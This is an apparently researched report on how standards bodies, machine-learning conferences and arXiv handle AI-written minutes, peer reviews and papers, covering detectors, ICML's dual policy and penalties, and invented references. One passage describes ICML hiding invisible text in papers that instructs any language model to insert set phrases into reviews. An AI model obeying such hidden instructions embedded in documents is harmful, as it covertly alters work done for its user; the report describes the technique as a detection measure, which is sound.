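IEC and ISO prefer to destroy recordings after the committee has approved the minutes, and they let people use the recordings in disputes over what happened. This works better for AI-assisted minutes than IEEE SA's approach, because participants may notice a mistake only when they read the minutes before approving them. By then, the IEEE SA officer may already have deleted the recording.

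W3C groups traditionally have a person write down the discussion as it happens. The W3C Advisory Board values this because the scribe has to interpret how participants understood each other. It fears that AI would attribute remarks to the wrong people, get facts wrong and fill the minutes with irrelevant detail.

*Arguments about AI summarisation* (2025), a blog post, quotes similar complaints, apparently from a W3C discussion. The person quoted had seen AI summaries that looked reasonable but missed the point, and others that were either long and vague or short and wrong. They also thought that AI "normalises" what people say, replacing an unusual idea with what most people would have said. Models have improved since then, so mistakes are probably less common, but normalising could still hide the most important objection.

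Human scribes also miss things, especially when they want to join the discussion. A group could keep its scribe and use an AI transcript only to check names and wording. This would catch many mistakes while leaving the scribe to decide what matters.

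## ICML and ICLR: AI-written peer reviews

The communities described so far mostly worry that AI will give their reviewers too much to read. Large machine-learning conferences share that worry, but some of their reviewers have also used AI to write reviews. In November 2025, a detector classified about a fifth of the reviews at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as entirely AI-generated. In March 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected 497 papers because people who had agreed to review without AI had used it.

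In computer science, conferences like ICML and ICLR publish full papers and often carry as much prestige as journals. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report that submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. To find enough reviewers, ICML requires submitting authors to nominate one co-author per paper as a "reciprocal reviewer". Many reviewers therefore serve because they have to, which gives them a reason to finish quickly. Area chairs oversee the reviews and recommend which papers to accept.

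### One review in five

Graham Neubig, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, became suspicious of reviews that seemed unusually wordy and asked for non-standard statistical analyses. According to Slashdot's *Major AI Conference Flooded With Peer Reviews Written Fully By AI*, he offered a reward to anyone who would scan the submissions to ICLR 2026 for AI-generated text. Outsiders could check the reviews because ICLR makes them public. The company that sells the Pangram detector responded the next day and screened all 75,800 reviews. It judged 15,899 of them (21%) to be fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half, as Emi (2025) reports in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*.

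The company used a new model, EditLens, to sort text into five classes from fully human-written to fully AI-generated. Emi gives its false positive rate as 1 in 10,000. When the company ran it on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT, EditLens wrongly classed about 1 in 1,000 as lightly edited by AI and none as fully AI-generated. Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, it would wrongly flag only about eight of the 75,800 reviews, so the base-rate problem that undermined Stack Overflow's detectors hardly matters here.

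But the 2022 reviews can't be used to measure how well EditLens distinguishes AI-written reviews from human-written reviews polished by a model. The distinction matters because ICLR allowed reviewers to use AI for spelling and grammar. Kim and colleagues cite a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors often classed polished human reviews as AI-written. The 21% figure is therefore good evidence that models produced much of the text, but weaker evidence of how many reviewers broke the rules.

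Reviews with more AI text had higher scores, so Emi thinks many reviewers also let AI judge the papers. Emi argues that the scores should have been about the same if reviewers had used AI only to phrase their own opinions. That doesn't follow, since reviewers who rely on AI may be more lenient or less expert to begin with. ICML's randomised trial, described below, found almost no difference in scores between reviewers who could use AI for some tasks and reviewers who couldn't use it at all.

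The AI-generated reviews were also longer, and authors have to answer whatever a reviewer asks. One author reported receiving 40 AI-generated questions in one review.

### ICLR's response

ICLR had already told reviewers to disclose any use of language models and made them responsible for what they submitted. On 19 November, the day after Emi's post, ICLR (2025) explained how it would enforce those rules. The organisers would use detectors to decide which reviews to examine first, and rely on area chairs to identify the bad ones. Reviewers whose work contained false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. ICLR asked authors to report such reviews confidentially, with evidence.

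This approach protects a reviewer who only used AI to tidy up their English. It also resembles LLVM's rule on extractive contributions, because the organisers can act on a bad review without proving who wrote it. But a reviewer who had a model write a bland, accurate review would probably avoid a penalty, even though ICLR regards passing off a model's opinion as one's own as a possible ethics violation. If area chairs spent ten minutes checking each of the 15,899 reviews, they would also need about 2,650 hours.

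### Two policies at ICML

ICML banned reviewers from using AI in 2025. For 2026 its organisers decided that any single rule would alienate many of them. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, recall that some senior researchers considered blanket bans unrealistic, while others warned that AI-written reviews were damaging authors' trust. In a survey of past reviewers, about 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred being allowed some AI help. Only 74 people answered. ICML adopted both rules:

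- **Policy A** forbids language models at every stage of reviewing, except for accidental use through tools such as web search and spelling checkers.
- **Policy B** allows reviewers to use models to understand a paper, find related work and polish a review they have written. They may not ask a model to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses, suggest questions or draft the review.

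Under Policy B, reviewers could upload a paper only to services that don't train on it and that limit how long they keep it. The organisers admitted that they could not realistically enforce this.

Authors chose whether to require Policy A or allow Policy B for their paper. Under ICML's rules, papers whose authors required Policy A went only to reviewers following that policy, while other papers could have reviewers following either. Reviewers also stated a preference, and the organisers assigned each of them one policy for all the papers they reviewed. Anyone who required Policy A for their own paper had to be willing to review under it. This stopped authors from demanding AI-free reviews while using AI to review other people's work, and helped ensure there were enough reviewers for Policy A.

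Authors required Policy A for 29.4% of main-track papers, although about half of those surveyed had said they would. Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred Policy A, 33.9% preferred Policy B and the rest accepted either. The organisers did not put anyone who strongly preferred Policy B under Policy A, so every reviewer they later penalised had either asked for the ban or agreed to it.

The difference between what Policy B allows and what it forbids can be small. A reviewer may ask a model to clarify any part of a paper but not to summarise the whole. *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, by a reviewer under Policy B, describes using a model to check whether a paper had compared its method fairly with older ones. This can mean searching an appendix and several cited papers, and the reviewer admits skimming such details when tired. That seems a good use of AI, but it is also close to judging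 the paper's weaknesses.

### Finding violations by marking the papers

ICML's organisers decided whom to penalise by hiding text in each paper they sent out, not by using general AI detectors. People reading the paper would not see the text, but it instructed any language model that processed the file to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers then searched for those phrases in reviews written under Policy A.

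Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, explain why innocent reviewers were very unlikely to set this off. The organisers drew the two phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000. Let *N* be the number of phrases on the list and *m* the number that a human-written review happens to contain. The chance that the organisers drew two of those is roughly

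(*m*/*N*)².

A review containing ten of the listed phrases would have about a 1 in 289 million chance of being wrongly flagged. Even if all of ICML's roughly 80,000 reviews came under Policy A and each contained ten listed phrases, the expected number of wrong flags would be about 0.0003. The organisers calculated the chance of wrongly flagging at least one Policy A review as 0.0001.

Error rates for general detectors are usually given per text, so the number of expected mistakes grows with the number of texts. ICML's figure instead covers all the Policy A reviews together. The chance of a wrong flag also depends on the organisers' random draw, so people who write stiffly or in a second language are at no greater risk than others. The idea came from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), by Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah. They mixed 100 marked AI-generated reviews into collections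 of real ones, and two of their three kinds of mark identified all 100 without flagging a real review.

A person also checked every flagged review, mainly to make sure the reviewer had not simply noticed the hidden text and mentioned it. The organisers flagged and deleted 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. If more than half of a reviewer's reviews were flagged, as happened with 51 people, the organisers deleted all of that person's reviews and removed them from the reviewer pool.

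ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, without considering their merits because their reciprocal reviewers had written flagged reviews. Of the 506 flagged reviewers, 398 had been nominated as reciprocal reviewers for these papers, and the other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration. The organisers' first announcement wrongly connected the rejected papers to all 506 reviewers, and they corrected it on 26 March.

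### Should co-authors lose their paper?

The penalty also fell on co-authors who had done nothing wrong. ICML had more than three times as many authors as papers, so an average rejected paper probably had at least two authors besides the offender. A doctoral student might have a year's work rejected because a co-author submitted a chatbot's review of another paper.

The organisers can reply that authors knew the risk. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warns that if a reviewer neglects their duties or breaks the AI policy, the conference may reject every paper on which they are an author. Co-authors also choose their reciprocal reviewer and can pick someone reliable. This argument applies better to senior authors than to students, who may have little say in the choice. NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, at least tells all co-authors which of them are reviewing.

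A milder penalty might not work. Many reviewers take part only because the rules require it, so removing them from the pool may be a relief. Their names are also hidden from authors, which protects their reputations. ICML could instead bar offenders from submitting papers the following year, so that future co-authors would know about the ban before starting work with them. This would also penalize the 108 flagged reviewers who lost no paper under the reciprocal reviewing rule.

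Removing so many reviews and papers also disrupted the conference. Area chairs had to replace some of the deleted reviews, and other reviewers had already finished work on papers that ICML then rejected. The organisers warned that some reviewers might stop responding after ICML rejected their own papers.

### How many violations did ICML miss?

Agarwal and colleagues concede that the method may catch only the most careless reviewers, who upload a paper to a model and paste its answer into the form. In the organisers' tests, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time, but a reviewer could remove the instruction or rewrite the model's answer. Although word of the method spread early in the review period, it still caught 506 people.

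Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers and area chairs anonymously afterwards and received 1,486 responses. Of the respondents who had reviewed under Policy A, 22.5% said they had used a language model anyway. Reviewers' stated preferences imply that between 2,700 and about 11,100 of them worked under Policy A, excluding late recruits, so the organisers caught between 5% and 19% of Policy A reviewers. Some of the AI users who weren't caught may have used it only to understand a paper, which would leave no phrases in the review.

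Pangram's detector gave a higher estimate of AI use, classing only 52.2% of Policy A reviews as human-written, compared with 37.0% under Policy B. Spelling and grammar tools, which Policy A allows, may partly explain the higher estimate. But some reviewers probably also didn't admit to using AI in the survey, so there were almost certainly many more violations than the 795 flagged reviews.

The reviewers who weren't caught were not necessarily more honest, since someone could avoid detection by rewording a review written entirely by a model, while someone who pasted in one paragraph might be caught. *AI's latest casualty peer review and how to prevent more* argues that the 51 people with mostly flagged reviews had probably let a model do their thinking. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the phrases prove only that the reviews contained text from a model. Agarwal and colleagues say they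 did not judge reviewers' intentions or the quality of their work.

Enforcing Policy B was even harder, because it allows AI-polished text. In the survey, 36.5% of reviewers under Policy B admitted to at least one use that it explicitly forbids. They often blamed their workload or uncertainty about what the policy allowed. Allowing some AI use did not stop reviewers from breaking the rules, though it may have made them more willing to admit it.

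### ICLR's trial of AI feedback

ICLR had already tested a different use of AI, in which a person writes the review and a model suggests improvements. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues randomly divided the 2025 conference's papers into three equal groups (*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, 2025). They selected all the reviews in one group for feedback, half in another and none in the third.

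An hour after a reviewer submitted a selected review, a system built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked it for vague criticism, questions already answered in the paper and unprofessional remarks. Two copies of the model proposed comments, and three further steps merged, checked and formatted them. The system did not suggest new criticisms of the paper. In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. The system pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked instead about Llama 3 on a particular dataset.

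The system sent feedback on 18,946 reviews, at about 50 cents per review. Reviewers then updated 26.6% of them, compared with 9.4% of reviews in the control group. Being selected for feedback made reviews 14 words longer on average, and authors' replies about 6% longer. Acceptance rates did not differ significantly: 32.3% for papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% for the others.

The trial shows convincingly that feedback led people to revise their reviews, but the evidence that the revisions were better is weaker. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89% of the time. However, Thakkar and colleagues had chosen these reviews from people who followed most of the suggestions, and did not compare them with reviews that people had revised without feedback.

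Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed and interviewed reviewers who had received the feedback. The reviewers welcomed help with clarity but resisted suggestions that challenged their judgement. This resistance may be healthy, since a reviewer usually has more expertise than the tool's developers could assume, but it also limits how much such a tool can improve a review that is clear but wrong.

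The ICLR tool also gives reviewers more to do, because they have to read its comments and revise their reviews. It may improve reviews, but it won't help a conference find more reviewers.

### What ICML's trial found

ICML also compared its two policies by randomly assigning one to some of the papers and reviewers that could accept either. About 27% of papers in each group were accepted, and their average scores differed by 0.01. Reviews under Policy B were 5.5–7.7% longer. Area chairs rated them 0.08 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, partly because of their length.

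The trial measured the effect of a policy that many people ignored, so AI use itself may have had a larger effect. If the policy changes quality only by changing how many reviewers use AI, then

effect of AI use = effect of policy / difference in AI use.

In the survey, 91.5% of reviewers under Policy B and 22.5% under Policy A reported using AI. Dividing 0.08 by the difference of 0.69 gives an effect of about 0.12, which is still small. But Pangram's estimates differed by only about 15 percentage points, which would imply an effect of about 0.5. The trial is therefore good evidence that allowing limited AI use did no obvious harm, but it does not establish how much AI helped the people who used it.

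### AI reviews alongside human ones

The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence went further in autumn 2025, as Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*. It gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation, in addition to the human reviews. The system examined each paper in five stages, ran code to check calculations, searched for related work and then criticised its own draft. It finished every review in less than a day, for under $1 per paper.

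In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The AI did best at finding technical errors, where it scored 0.67 points higher on a scale from −2 to 2. But it was also more likely to overemphasize minor problems and make technical mistakes. About 47% of reviewers and chairs agreed that it had raised concerns a person would have struggled to find, and 49% agreed that it had missed things a person would probably have caught.

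The survey was voluntary and respondents knew which reviews came from AI. Authors favoured the AI reviews more strongly than reviewers and chairs did, perhaps because the AI had not recommended rejecting their papers. Only 13.8% of reviewers and chairs said an AI review had changed their view of a paper, so the AI reviews' influence on decisions may have been modest.

Newer evidence is more favourable to AI. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews were better than those by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, even though editors and authors had judged the expert reviews unusually good. They also cite two comparisons at medical journals with opposite results. At *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT, while editors at a cardiology journal preferred AI reviews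 on five of seven criteria.

Human reviewers are not very good at finding errors. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which researchers inserted a flaw into a paper and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. If AI is now better at this, banning it means more mistakes go undetected. But a conference can get an AI review itself for under a dollar, so it doesn't need reviewers to supply them secretly. If three reviewers submit reviews from the same model under their own names, the author gets fewer independent opinions than the organizers think.

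In its 2026 trial, led by Biswas, NeurIPS is testing how people and AI might work together. It randomly assigned volunteers' papers to one of three conditions: no AI, an AI assistant with little guidance, or the same assistant with more structured guidance. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing the condition. NeurIPS had apparently not published results by early December. Unlike ICML's trial, this one records what reviewers ask the assistant, so it should provide more evidence about which uses help.

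### The latest rules

| Conference | What reviewers may do | Possible loss of their own papers |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | Use no AI under Policy A, or limited AI under Policy B | For breaking the policy or neglecting their duties |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Share papers only with AI tools that NeurIPS has approved | As a last resort, for gross negligence |
| NeurIPS 2026, Evaluations and Datasets track | Use no AI | As a last resort, for gross negligence |
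| ICLR 2027 | Use limited AI help if they disclose it | For AI-generated falsehoods or low-quality reviews |

ICML does not appear to have announced its 2027 policy. The NeurIPS main track has become slightly more permissive than in 2025, when it told reviewers not to share papers with any language model.

ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* adds a stronger disclosure rule. Anyone who uses AI to write or edit part of a review must also submit their original assessment, written without AI, and their exchanges with the model. Authors don't see this material, but senior chairs can compare it with the final review. If the two differ substantially, ICLR may treat the review as a misrepresentation and reject the reviewer's papers or restrict their future submissions.

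Chairs learn much more from a reviewer's original text than from a label such as the Linux kernel's Assisted-by tag, because they can see whether the model changed the reviewer's opinion. A dishonest reviewer can still have AI write the "original". Requiring the original may work best by making AI less convenient to use. ICLR suggests reviewers skip the model and submit their own text, since it is more interested in their "unedited thoughts".

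Hiemstra (2026) put ICLR submissions for 2027 at about 60,000, roughly three times the previous year's total. At four reviews per paper, ICLR would need 240,000 reviews. In September it offered authors free feedback from a Google AI tool before they submitted. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) announced the offer in *Making Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*. Reviewers cannot see the feedback. At ICML, 35.4% of responding authors with theoretical results said the tool had found significant gaps that took more than an hour to fix. Fixing such gaps before submission saves reviewers some work, but the tool does not reduce the number of papers.

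Hiemstra called AI reviewing "completely insane" and suggested that conferences invite speakers instead of reviewing submissions. Hiemstra thinks this could also improve the representation of women and of researchers from low-income countries. Inviting speakers would remove most of the reviewing, but researchers unknown to the organisers would lose a way to get noticed.

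## arXiv: AI-generated papers and invented references

arXiv is a free online archive of preprints, which are papers that researchers make public without waiting for peer review. Many machine-learning researchers post their papers there before any conference has reviewed them. The archive started in 1991 and covers physics, mathematics, computer science, economics and several other fields. According to Physics Today, it holds nearly 3 million preprints.

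Volunteer moderators with advanced degrees screen each submission before it appears on arXiv. They check that it is in the right subject category, looks like a scholarly paper and might interest researchers in the field. They can reject work that lacks originality or substance, but they do not referee it or send authors feedback. This screening is much quicker than peer review, but it works less well when a model can give a paper with no substance the right sections, equations and tone.

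arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. That works out at growth of about 10% a year over the first eight years and 40% a year over the last two. The latest month's submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. These totals include good papers that AI helped people finish sooner, so they measure the moderators' workload better than they measure slop.

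### Review articles and position papers

arXiv's first big restriction applied to two kinds of paper in computer science: review articles, which survey existing research, and position papers, which argue for an opinion. Under the rule that *Attention Authors* (2025) announced on 31 October, a journal or conference must have peer reviewed and accepted such a paper before its authors can submit it. The announcement, which 404 Media quotes, blamed generative AI for making papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new research results.

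Moderators can apply this rule without working out whether a person or an AI wrote a paper, but it keeps out careful reviews written by people. A position paper about a current dispute may be out of date by the time a conference accepts it, and a survey is most useful to newcomers while the field is still changing. Stanford Libraries responded by inviting Stanford's computer scientists to put these papers in the university's repository, but this doesn't help authors elsewhere.

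arXiv replied that the rule was not technically new. According to The Decoder, review articles and position papers had never been on its list of accepted content, and moderators had let them in at their discretion when they were rare and usually good. Ordinary research papers, including those on the social effects of technology, are unaffected. arXiv says it lacks the resources to check quality in depth and must rely on outside reviewers.

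That is a fair account of arXiv's limits, but it offers little to authors who had come to depend on the moderators' discretion. It also shifts the work to journals and conferences that are short of reviewers themselves. ICML found that some reviewers have a model write their reviews.

### New authors and prolific authors

Until January 2026, first-time authors needed only an email address from a university or research institution to submit to arXiv. Since 21 January, they have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field (Library Learning Space, 2026). Ralph Wijers, who then chaired arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. He believed AI had generated a large fraction of the fraudulent submissions.

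Endorsement resembles Ghostty's vouching system but improves on it by expecting endorsers to know the author or see the paper, whereas a Ghostty maintainer vouches for someone before seeing any code. But endorsers need not read the paper closely or check that it is correct. The requirement mainly burdens people outside established research groups, who may not know anyone qualified to endorse them. arXiv suggests they look through the papers they cite for an author who can endorse them, and write to that person.

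Requiring an endorsement doesn't stop established authors from submitting too much. On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two new submissions per calendar month and three active submissions at once. Boboris explains that before AI, the time it took to write a paper limited how many people could submit, and moderators had to restrain only the few who far exceeded the usual rate. Boboris calls the new limit a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI heavily.

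Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that "a relatively small proportion of authors" were sending many poor papers, which delayed other people's work by days or weeks. If he is right, a limit per person suits arXiv better than it suits a software project that gets one bad pull request from each of hundreds of strangers. arXiv has also complained of "salami" papers, which divide one study into several publications. A monthly limit gives researchers a reason to combine these into one paper.

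The limit applies to the person who submits the paper, so co-authors can easily get around it by taking turns, and telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to do so. Five co-authors could submit ten papers a month between them, compared with two for someone working alone.

Avasthi (2026) has a more basic objection, that the number of volunteer moderators now determines how much science arXiv can record each month. Researchers with AI tools and automated laboratories can get from a question to a result in days, and Avasthi argues that their work is still human science because people choose the questions and judge the answers. Rejected submissions also count towards the limit, so a mistaken rejection uses up half of an author's monthly allowance. But without a limit, moderators would still run out of time, and everyone would wait longer. Avasthi's objection is therefore a case for finding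 a faster way to screen papers, which arXiv says it is trying to do.

### A year's ban for unchecked AI output

In May 2026 Dietterich announced on social media that arXiv would ban authors for a year if a submission contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked a language model's output. He gave three examples, which 404 Media quotes:

- references to papers that do not exist
- remarks from the chatbot to its user, such as an offer to make further changes to a summary
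- a note saying that the figures in a table are illustrative and that the author should replace them with real ones

arXiv was already penalising people for breaking its code of conduct, but had no standard penalty for careless use of AI. Dietterich told Nature that it was publicising the penalty as a deterrent and that moderators would consider appeals.

The announcement also said that after the one-year ban, an author could submit only work that a reputable peer-reviewed venue had accepted. This requirement had no stated end, and for someone who uses arXiv to share results early, it would be a heavier penalty than the ban itself. In July, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a milder policy to CERN Courier (2026). Suspended authors can ask for reinstatement. arXiv will sometimes ask them for peer-reviewed work first, and it typically lifts the restriction after three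 such submissions.

arXiv finds suspect papers with a detection algorithm, and readers can report any that it misses. All the co-authors are normally responsible, provided they agreed to be listed. Some have not: Sigurðsson mentions people who submitted papers in the name of a scientific collaboration they did not belong to. If a paper comes from a team of thousands, arXiv will leave the team to find and discipline whoever posted it, though it may suspend that person as well. This is more forgiving than ICML's penalty, which cost co-authors their paper because of a review they had not written. But an ordinary co-author who never looked at the reference list can still lose a year.

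The economist Jim Miller thinks a one-year ban is too long for what may be an honest mistake. He told Times Higher Education that an invented reference deserves "a speeding ticket", not "the death penalty" (*Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*). Natalie Khalil, whose company sells AI tools for peer review, objected that banned researchers would publish elsewhere. Dietterich answered that this was no reason for arXiv to host their work. Research integrity experts mostly welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026).

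Miller has a point about the length of the ban, since a careless but honest author suffers as much as a fraudulent one. A short suspension for a first offence, with a chance to correct the paper, would probably deter most people who only needed a reason to check their references. It would do less to stop paper mills, which sell places on a paper's author list and, according to Dietterich, are responsible for some of the AI-generated papers.

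### Why an invented reference is better evidence than a detector score

An accused author can do little about a detector score except deny it, but anyone can check a reference by looking for the paper in the journal's archive and on the web. If the paper does not exist, the author cannot have read it. The result does not depend on writing style, so checking references avoids the main unfairness of detectors towards people writing in a second language. It also tests for what arXiv objects to, which is failure to check AI output, not the use of AI.

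Finding an invented reference can still take some effort, because models assemble them from real parts. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine one about brief therapy sessions for mental health. The three listed authors had published together on similar subjects, the journal was real, and the volume and page numbers were plausible. Even the DOI, the permanent code that identifies a publication, began like others from that journal, but neither the DOI nor the title led to a publication.

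Naddaf and Quill describe an experiment in which researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now well out of date, write six literature reviews containing 176 references. Nearly 20% of the references were invented and 45% of the rest had errors, so about 44% were entirely correct.

Those errors in references to real papers create the hardest cases. The computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac found that a paper in a dental journal had cited a work of his that he did not recognise. The title resembled one of his preprints, but the reference listed *Nature* as the journal and gave a DOI that led elsewhere. One of the paper's authors said that ChatGPT had suggested the reference, that the team had verified its sources independently, and that the corrupted version had been included by mistake during drafting. The journal corrected the paper. Because the work did exist, it would be hard to treat the error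 as conclusive evidence of anything worse than sloppy editing.

People make mistakes in references too, but usually simpler ones, such as a wrong year or a misspelt name. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Ansari of 100 invented references in 53 papers from NeurIPS 2025. Two-thirds were complete fabrications, and all 100 were wrong in several respects. A reference with a false title, false authors and a dead DOI is therefore much better evidence of unchecked AI output than one with only a false DOI.

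It is less clear whether an invented reference means the rest of the paper is unreliable. Dietterich asks what else authors have failed to check if they did not check something so simple. That is a good reason to distrust a literature review. But an author may have done an experiment carefully and then asked a chatbot to format the bibliography, without realising that it might change the titles. Chris Graf, who leads research integrity at the publisher Springer Nature, says some authors have documented an innocent cause, such as a translation tool, and shown that the rest of the paper was sound. More often, he says, papers with invented references have wider problems.

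This kind of evidence will probably become rarer. The librarian Aaron Tay tested 100 references from AI research tools that retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. Tay concludes that such tools almost never invent references but still cite real papers for claims those papers do not support. Only someone who reads the cited paper can catch that, and arXiv's moderators do not have the time. The ban may therefore miss people who are just as careless as those it catches but use better tools.

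### How many papers contain them

Naddaf and Quill report that Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe examined nearly 18,000 papers accepted by three computer science conferences. In 2025, 2.6% of the papers had at least one reference that could not be traced to a real publication, up from about 0.3% in 2024. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo looked at four other conferences from 2025 and estimated that 2–6% of papers had references with reworded titles or references to works they could not find.

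Counts like these are sensitive to small errors because a paper has many references. If a checking program wrongly flags a share *e* of genuine references, the chance that it flags at least one in a paper with *n* genuine references is

1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*.

A program that wrongly flags one genuine reference in 1,000 would have a nearly 5% chance of flagging an honest author's paper with 50 references. That is higher than the 2.6% rate in the first study. Programs do make such mistakes, because databases leave out many regional journals and works in languages other than English, and journals format their references differently.

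Researchers can deal with this by checking the flags by hand or by comparing them with an earlier period. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) takes the second approach. It treats the level of unmatched references before language models came into use as normal error and attributes only the later increase to AI. Applied roughly to the three conferences, with 2024 as the baseline, this method would attribute 2.3 percentage points of the 2.6% to AI. That may be slightly too low, because some authors were already using chatbots in 2024. The method gives a fairer estimate of the total but cannot identify the authors at fault, so arXiv could not use it to ban anybody.

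Nature's news team worked with Grounded AI, a company that sells reference-checking software, to rank more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers according to how suspicious their references looked. Reporters then searched by hand for the references in the 100 most suspicious publications. In 65 of them, they found at least one reference that did not seem to exist. In 22, the flagged references were genuine, and the reporters could not settle the other 13. So between 22% and 35% of these 100 were false alarms.

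Naddaf and Quill extrapolate from the 65 and estimate that more than 110,000 of the roughly 7 million publications from 2025 have invalid references. The true number could well be higher, because the reporters checked only the top 100 and smaller publishers have less money for screening. But the estimate assumes that five big publishers are typical of the rest, and not every invalid reference comes from AI.

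ICLR checked submissions before accepting them. The detection company GPTZero screened over 700,000 references in papers submitted for 2026 and flagged 9,000, in about 1,000 papers, for people to examine. ICLR rejected every paper in which it confirmed an invented reference, but would not say how many there were. People had to look up only about 1.3% of the references, which is a far better use of their time than reading whole papers for signs of AI.

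Journals penalize invented references differently. Springer Nature withdraws submissions that contain them, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may let authors revise if the errors do not affect the conclusions. The political scientist Alison Johnston, who helps edit a Taylor & Francis journal, is stricter than the publisher. Johnston rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 over fake references and does not let the authors resubmit those papers.

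### What authors must disclose

Academic venues largely agree that a paper's human authors are responsible for its contents. arXiv does not accept AI tools as authors, and anyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were produced. The journal *Nature* and the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large publisher of computer science research, also refuse to list AI as an author. NeurIPS told authors in 2025 that they were responsible for the whole paper, including the references.

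Disclosure rules vary more. arXiv asks authors to report significant use of text-generating AI, in line with the customs of their field. ACM has required authors to disclose AI-generated content, and *Nature* has asked them to document their use of language models in the methods section, though it exempts copy-editing. In 2025 NeurIPS asked authors to describe their use of a language model only if it was an important part of the research method. An author who had a chatbot draft the introduction might have to disclose this to ACM but not to NeurIPS.

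Few authors seem to disclose AI use. Yongyuan He and Yi Bu reported in late 2025 that they had searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023 and found only 76 (0.1%) that explicitly disclosed it. Nobody knows how many of the authors had used AI. If 5% had, about one in 50 of them disclosed it, and the rate falls below one in 200 if 22% had, the highest share that Liang and colleagues estimated for computer science papers in 2024.

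The search may have missed disclosures that were worded unusually or appeared only on a submission form, and many journals do not require authors to disclose language editing. But these gaps would have to be enormous to bring the figure near 14%, the share of flagged GitHub pull requests whose authors disclosed AI use at the outset. Authors have little to gain from disclosing AI use, since it may make reviewers suspicious and editors can rarely prove that a disclosure is missing.

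### Papers whose main results come from AI

arXiv has no separate category for a paper in which AI found the proof or designed and ran the analysis. It permits AI "as a tool in support of their research", as Gault quotes, if authors disclose it and the paper meets the usual standards of interest and originality. A person has to submit the paper and answer for it, and the monthly limit applies however good the results are. A researcher whose AI system produced ten sound theorems in October could post two papers that month, though nothing stops them from putting several theorems in each.

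An author can also take responsibility for a result without understanding it. LLVM expects contributors to answer questions about code that a model wrote for them. arXiv holds authors responsible for errors, but its moderators do not question them, so someone could post a correct AI-generated proof that they cannot follow. arXiv's penalties would not apply if the references were real and the author disclosed the use of AI. An author who had worked out a proof alone could still face a year's ban for including two chatbot-invented references in the introduction.
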